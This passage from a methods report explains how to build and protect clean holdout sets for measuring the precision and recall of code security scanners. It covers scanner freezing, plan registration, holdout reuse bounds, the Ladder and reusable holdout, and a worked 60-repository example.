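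Renaming can also help measure memory. Suppose a scanner's recall on public vulnerabilities falls from 80% to 62% after renaming. Some of that loss may come from removing legitimate clues, such as the function name `run_shell`, rather than from memory. The evaluator can estimate this part by renaming similar private code. If recall there falls from 55% to 50%, renaming alone lowers recall by about 5 percentage points, and the other 13 points of the loss on public code are probably due to recognition. The 13-point estimate is a minimum, because the model may still recognize some of the renamed programs.

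## Designing a holdout that stays clean

A team can avoid most of these leaks by setting whole repositories aside before it tunes anything, then scanning them once with the finished scanner. The team also needs a way to test its next release.

### The protocol

1. Choose the unit and define the population, which is the code that the result should apply to, such as every MCP server listed in one registry on a given date.
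2. Draw whole repositories at random. Splitting one repository's findings between development and test would put the same helper functions on both sides.
3. Group related repositories, using the methods in the previous section, and keep each group on one side.
4. Choose the size of the holdout from the margin of error that the result needs.
5. Write down the rubric, the gates, and the rules for duplicates, crashes and undecided findings.
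6. Freeze the scanner, and record its version and a hash of everything that affects its output.
7. Scan the holdout once, and save all the output, including findings that the filters suppress.
8. Judge the findings blind.
9. Report every count, from the number of repositories drawn to the number of findings left undecided.

Step 4 requires 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² independent findings, where p is the expected precision and m is the margin of error. For an expected precision of 60% and a margin of 7 points, that is 188 independent findings. If reviewers judge five findings from each repository and the correlation within a repository is 0.3, the clustering formula from the section on prevalence raises this to about 414 findings from 83 repositories (own calculation).

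Somebody who doesn't develop the scanner should keep the list of holdout repositories. The developers can rehearse the whole procedure on a few development repositories first, so that a wrong file format or missing package doesn't spoil the only holdout run.

### When the labels have to exist

Precision is measured on a scanner's findings, which don't exist until it runs, so the holdout can consist of unlabelled repositories. Reviewers judge the findings after the freeze, so there is no answer key to leak before then. Keeping hundreds of unlabelled repositories costs a team almost nothing.

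These judgments cover only what the frozen version reported. Suppose it made 100 findings, and the next version drops 30 and adds 40. The judgments cover the 70 findings that remain, but not the 40 new ones. Reviewers can therefore reuse their judgments for a version that only removes findings, but not for one with new rules.

Measuring recall requires a list of vulnerabilities compiled without using the scanner. People who haven't seen the scanner's output can search some of the holdout repositories by hand. Alternatively, the team can freeze the scanner, wait six months, and test it on vulnerabilities discovered since. Nobody could have tuned the scanner on those vulnerabilities, but six months may yield very few suitable cases.

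### Freezing the scanner and registering the plan

A version number isn't enough to identify a scanner, because rules, prompts and models can change without it. A freeze record might look like this:

```yaml
scanner: example-scan 2.4.0
source_commit: <full commit hash>
container: <SHA-256 of the image>
rules_and_filters: <SHA-256 of the folder>
prompts: <SHA-256 of the folder>
model: <dated model name>, <settings>
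gate: severity medium or above
runs_per_repository: 1
```

Changing even one character of a file will almost certainly change its SHA-256 hash. A team can't calculate a hash for a model that runs on another company's servers, so it should save every response and finish the scan within a few days, before the provider is likely to change the model. Scanners that use such a model can also give different answers on the same code. If the team wants several runs, the plan should specify how many and how to combine the results.

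The test code and the gates also need to be frozen. Wang and colleagues recorded the revision of each of their 13 sources for MaliciousSkillBench, and Truong-Le and colleagues carried their gates over unchanged from the development set.

Registering the plan means saving it before the scan in a place that gives it a date the team can't alter. This prevents the team from later choosing whichever unit or gate makes the results look best. If publishing the list of repositories would reveal the holdout, the team can publish a hash of the list and release the list later. The hashed file should also include a long random string, so that nobody can identify the list by hashing likely guesses.

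The plan should also specify when a rerun is allowed. A power cut is a good reason to restart the same frozen version. If a bug crashes the scanner, the team can report the crash as part of the result, or fix the bug and test the new version on other repositories.

### Testing several versions

A team that compares several gates or filters on the same holdout can be less certain of the results. If it fixes all the versions in advance, it can use a standard calculation to find out how much less.

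Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a measured share is far from the true one. For one version with n independent judged findings,

probability of an error above ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With k versions, the chance that at least one of them has an error this large is at most k times as high:

probability of any error above ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to d, the acceptable risk, and solving for ε gives

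ε = √(ln(2k/d) / 2n)

With a risk of 5%, all k measured precisions will be within this many percentage points of the true ones (own calculations).

| Versions fixed in advance | 100 findings each | 400 findings each | 1,600 findings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 5.8 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of versions. With 400 findings, testing fifty versions instead of one widens the margin as much as losing about half the findings would (own calculation). The versions can share findings, because the calculation only adds up each version's separate risk.

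The bound holds for any precision, so it is usually wider than necessary. For a single version with a precision near 60%, the ordinary margin is 4.8 points, while the bound gives 6.8. Dividing the 5% risk among fifty such versions raises these to about 8.1 and 9.7 points. But findings from the same repository aren't independent, so n should be closer to the effective number of findings than to the raw count.

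### Versions that depend on earlier scores

The calculation no longer works if developers see one version's score before they design the next, because the next version then depends on the data used to test it.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how contestants in a machine-learning competition can inflate their leaderboard score even when they see only their scores on the test set. The attack submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. With 400 items, half of them malicious, fifty random submissions would be enough to build a final set of answers that scores about 58% (own calculation), though it would still be right only half the time on any other items.

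Developers can cause the same problem without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who works with 10,000 measurements unrelated to the labels. The analyst keeps 500 that happen to correlate with the labels in both the training data and the holdout, then combines them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The holdout had 10,000 items, far more than most scanner tests.

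A guarantee for this situation has to cover every version the developers might have tested, whatever scores they received. The number of possible versions depends on how much the developers learn from each test. If they learn only whether a version passed, there are two possible next versions after the first test and four after the second. Ten tests could then involve 1,023 different versions, and the formula gives a margin of 11.5 points for that number with 400 findings. If they learn the exact score, which has 401 possible values, the number of possible versions grows much faster.

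The next table applies this reasoning to 400 independent findings and a 5% risk. Dwork and colleagues describe the general argument, but the figures were calculated for this report.

| What developers learn after each test | Margin after 10 tests | Margin after 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all the tests are over | 8.7 points | 9.7 points |
| Pass or fail, with no more tests after the second failure | 9.8 points | 11.6 points |
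| Pass or fail, with no limit on failures | 11.5 points | 22 points |
| The exact score | 27 points | 61 points |

Limiting the number of failures helps because developers learn very little from a long series of passes. A team can check many small releases against one holdout, as long as it stops testing after the second failure and the developers never see the findings. A margin of 61 points is too wide to be useful, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error will usually be much smaller.

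### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two methods return more than pass or fail while limiting how much developers learn about the holdout. One is the reusable holdout, by Dwork and colleagues, which places a program between the developers and the holdout. The program compares a version's score on the development data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the development score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

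In theory, this can support a huge number of tests, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts the limit at roughly the square of the number of items, compared with a limit proportional to the number of items for ordinary reuse. But these are growth rates, so they are little guide to the limit for a set of 400 findings.

The proven guarantee needs far more data. For 50 tests, a margin of 10 points and a budget that ends at the first sign of overfitting, the constants in the proof require about 1.3 million labels (own calculation). Dwork and colleagues say the constants aren't meant for direct use, and in their experiment the method worked with 10,000 labels and a threshold of 4 points.

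With only 400 findings in each set, that threshold would be too sensitive, and the program would use its budget on random differences. At a precision near 50%, two sets of this size differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time by chance (own calculation).

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is a simpler method. It reports a new score only if a version beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best score. This hides the small rises and falls that developers could exploit. In a test of the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score stayed within the error expected from chance, while an ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement.

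Its guarantee is also weak for small sets. With 400 findings and 50 tests, it ensures only that the best score is within about 44 points of the true value (own calculation). The guarantee is weaker still if one developer can use several accounts, because the data it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

Ordinary reuse may still be less harmful than these figures suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition, in which contestants saw scores based on 3,600 items. When they compared the leading entries on the other 8,400 items, they found little sign of overfitting. They attribute this to many contestants using the leaderboard only to check for a clear improvement, which the Ladder does automatically. A scanner test with a few hundred findings is much less protected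 by its size, so one planned test or a strict pass-or-fail check is a better choice than either method.

### Keeping a supply of clean tests

For precision, the best remedy is usually a fresh set of repositories for each release. Most of the extra work is reviewing, and a release that adds rules would need some of that anyway. It also helps to run the previous release on the new repositories, because otherwise a low score could come from either the new filters or harder code. If the previous release has 50% precision on those repositories and the new one has 55%, the new filters raised precision by 5 points.

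Agbetsise's benchmark for the getdebug scanner also grows one application at a time, so the first score on each new application is the most informative. For the third application, the company chose a web framework that it already knew its detector wouldn't handle, so that first score would be too low.

If suitable repositories are scarce, a team can keep a rotating reserve. It might set aside 120 repositories, test each release on 40 of them, and then move those 40 to the development set. This gives three clean tests, each with a wider margin of error than one test on all 120. The team should assign repositories to releases at random, because otherwise it may use the easy ones first.

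Recall tests need more protection, because their labels exist beforehand and are hard to replace. An outside custodian can hold the labels, run the frozen scanner and return only the totals. Feiglin and Dar designed their benchmark to allow this. Developers submit an agent in a container, and the benchmark runs it without the field that reveals the label. The benchmark's name includes the dates of the vulnerabilities it covers, so that later editions can move past the training cutoffs of newer models. But the data are public, so developers can still tune on them before submitting. A custodian should keep the data private, block the scanner from sending reports to its vendor, and log every run so that the vendor can't publish only its best one.

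Competitions often publish the tasks and keep only the answers private. Kaggle, for example, scores submissions on one part of the test set during a contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. Publishing only the tasks works for any scanner that developers can run themselves, and it lets others check what the test contains. But developers can also study the test code and label it themselves or with a language model.

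### Whether unlabelled test code leaks

Developers can learn from holdout code even without labels. Suppose a team runs its scanner on the holdout and gets 900 findings in one automatically generated file. A developer will probably add a filter for such files before anyone has judged any of the findings. The filter may be sensible, but the scanner has now been tuned using the holdout.

*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this problem. In the study, an AI agent starts with an empty set of rules for Joern, a program that turns code into a searchable graph. The agent writes rules and runs them on a collection of programs. A second language model, the critic, judges the findings and points out where the rules may have missed something. The agent then revises the rules, and the system keeps the set that does best by the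 critic's judgments.

The programs were the 1,230 test cases of the OWASP Benchmark for Python, 452 of them vulnerable. Neither model received the labels. Over eight runs, the final rules averaged 78% precision, 73% recall and an F1 of 0.742. But these scores come from the same programs the agent had read and used to revise its rules, and there was no separate test set.

The critic's judgments supplied much of the information that labels would have supplied. The agent removed 665 findings that the critic had doubted, of which 568 (85%) were false positives and 97 were real vulnerabilities. The system also rewarded rules for covering the benchmark's 14 types of vulnerability, so information about which types to look for came from the benchmark too.

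The score is therefore not a clean estimate of performance on new code, even though the labels stayed secret. The study can't show how much seeing the test code affected the score. Without the critic, the average F1 was 0.713, but the agent still worked on the same programs, so this comparison measures only the critic's contribution. A better experiment would develop the rules on one group of programs and test them on another, keeping programs built from the same template in the same group.

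Melo and colleagues compare their system with CodeQL, whose F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.70 after an agent tuned it with access to the labels. They used those same labels to choose the best of nine tuned versions. The 0.70 is therefore a tuned score too, and the comparison doesn't establish which tool would do better on other data. They acknowledge that both of their models may have seen similar programs during training, and that their evidence supports a narrower claim than "without labels".

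They also ran a small test on real projects. The agent wrote rules for a project as it was just before a vulnerability appeared, and the test checked whether those rules caught the vulnerability afterwards. The rules caught 10 of 19 vulnerabilities. Rules from the same project caught nine of these, and only rules from two other projects caught the tenth. Most rules were tested only on their own project, so the result provides little evidence of how well they work on other projects.

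Whether this exposure counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. If a company's product adapts itself to each customer's code, a fair test can let it adapt to each holdout repository too. The company then freezes the adaptation method instead of the rules, and its developers see nothing until the test is over. A company that sends every customer the same rules has no such adaptation to test, so it should keep even the unlabelled holdout away from its developers and their agents.

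### A plan for 60 repositories and two reviewers

Suppose a small team has drawn 60 MCP servers at random from a registry. One developer maintains the scanner, and the two reviewers don't work on it. One reviewer checks the servers for copies and finds three that share a template and two that are forks of the same project, so the 60 servers form 57 groups. A script assigns 20 servers to development and 40 to the holdout, keeping each group together.

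Five findings from each of the 40 servers would give the team 200 findings, equivalent to about 91 independent ones if the correlation within a server is 0.3. At 60% precision, the margin of error would be about 10 points. Keeping half the holdout for the next release would widen it to about 14 points (own calculations). The registry has plenty of other servers, so the team decides to use all 40 now and draw new ones later.

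The written plan contains these decisions:

- The main result is the share of all findings of medium severity or above that are true.
- A finding is true if untrusted data reaches a dangerous function, no check makes it safe, and the tool isn't meant to allow this.
- Reviewers judge every finding from a server with up to five, and a random five from any other server. Each judged finding counts in proportion to the number it represents.
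- Findings that remain undecided after discussion count as false in the main result and as true in a second calculation.
- Servers that crash the scanner stay in the report.

The developer tunes the scanner on the 20 development servers. Meanwhile, the reviewers search ten randomly chosen holdout servers by hand and record 12 vulnerabilities, which they don't show to the developer. The developer then freezes version 2.4.0, the team publishes the hashes, and a reviewer runs the scanner. It crashes on two servers, finds nothing in eight and reports 300 findings in the other 30.

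| Findings per server | Servers | All findings | Judged | True | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 18 | 54 | 54 | 35 | 17 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 150 | 50 | 28 | 21 | 1 |
| 48 | 2 | 96 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 300 | 114 | 66 | 45 | 3 |

At ten findings an hour, each reviewer takes about 11 hours to judge all 114. The reviewers agree on 101 before discussing them, then settle ten of the other 13.

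The raw share of true findings is 66 out of 114, or 58%, but this gives too little weight to the servers with many findings. Each judged finding in the second row represents three findings, and each one in the third row represents 9.6. The estimated number of true findings is therefore 35 + 28 × 3 + 3 × 9.6, or about 148 of 300. This gives a precision of 49%, which would rise to 51% if the undecided findings were true.

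Suppose resampling whole servers gives an interval of 35% to 64%. That is wider than planned, mainly because only 30 servers had findings and two of them produced almost a third of the findings. A team that needs a margin of 10 points should draw more repositories than the simple formula suggests.

The scanner found 7 of the 12 vulnerabilities from the manual search, a recall of 58% with an interval of 32% to 81% (own calculation). This shows that the scanner misses some vulnerabilities that people can find, but the interval is too wide to compare the scanner with a similar tool.

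### When a clean holdout was impossible

After the test, the developer reads the false findings and writes 11 filters for version 2.5.0. A customer needs the release before the reviewers can judge findings from new servers. On the 40 old servers, precision is now 71%, estimated from the 82 judged findings that remain. The team can still publish this figure if it explains where it came from:

> We have not tested Example Scan 2.5.0 on code that its developer had never seen. On 40 MCP servers, we estimate that 71% of its findings are true, based on 82 judged findings. The developer had read the false findings from these servers and written 11 filters to remove them, so precision on other servers is probably lower. Our last clean result is for version 2.4.0, which did not have these filters. Its precision was 49%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 64%. It crashed on 2 of the 40 servers, and we counted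 3 of 114 judged findings as false because we could not decide them. It found 7 of the 12 vulnerabilities that our reviewers had found by hand in ten of the servers. We have not measured recall for version 2.5.0. We drew the servers at random from one registry. Both reviewers work for us. The list of servers, all the verdicts and the text of the filters are public.

A statement like this should specify whether the developers had access to the code, the findings, the verdicts or only the total score, because each gives them a different amount of information. It should also give the number of versions they tried and the training cutoffs of any language models in the scanner.

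Sometimes only part of a holdout leaks. If a developer accidentally opened 6 of 40 repositories, the team can calculate precision with and without them and use the figure for the other 34 as the main result. The team should exclude all six, including any on which the scanner did badly. If nobody knows which repositories the developers saw, the team should describe the whole set as development data.
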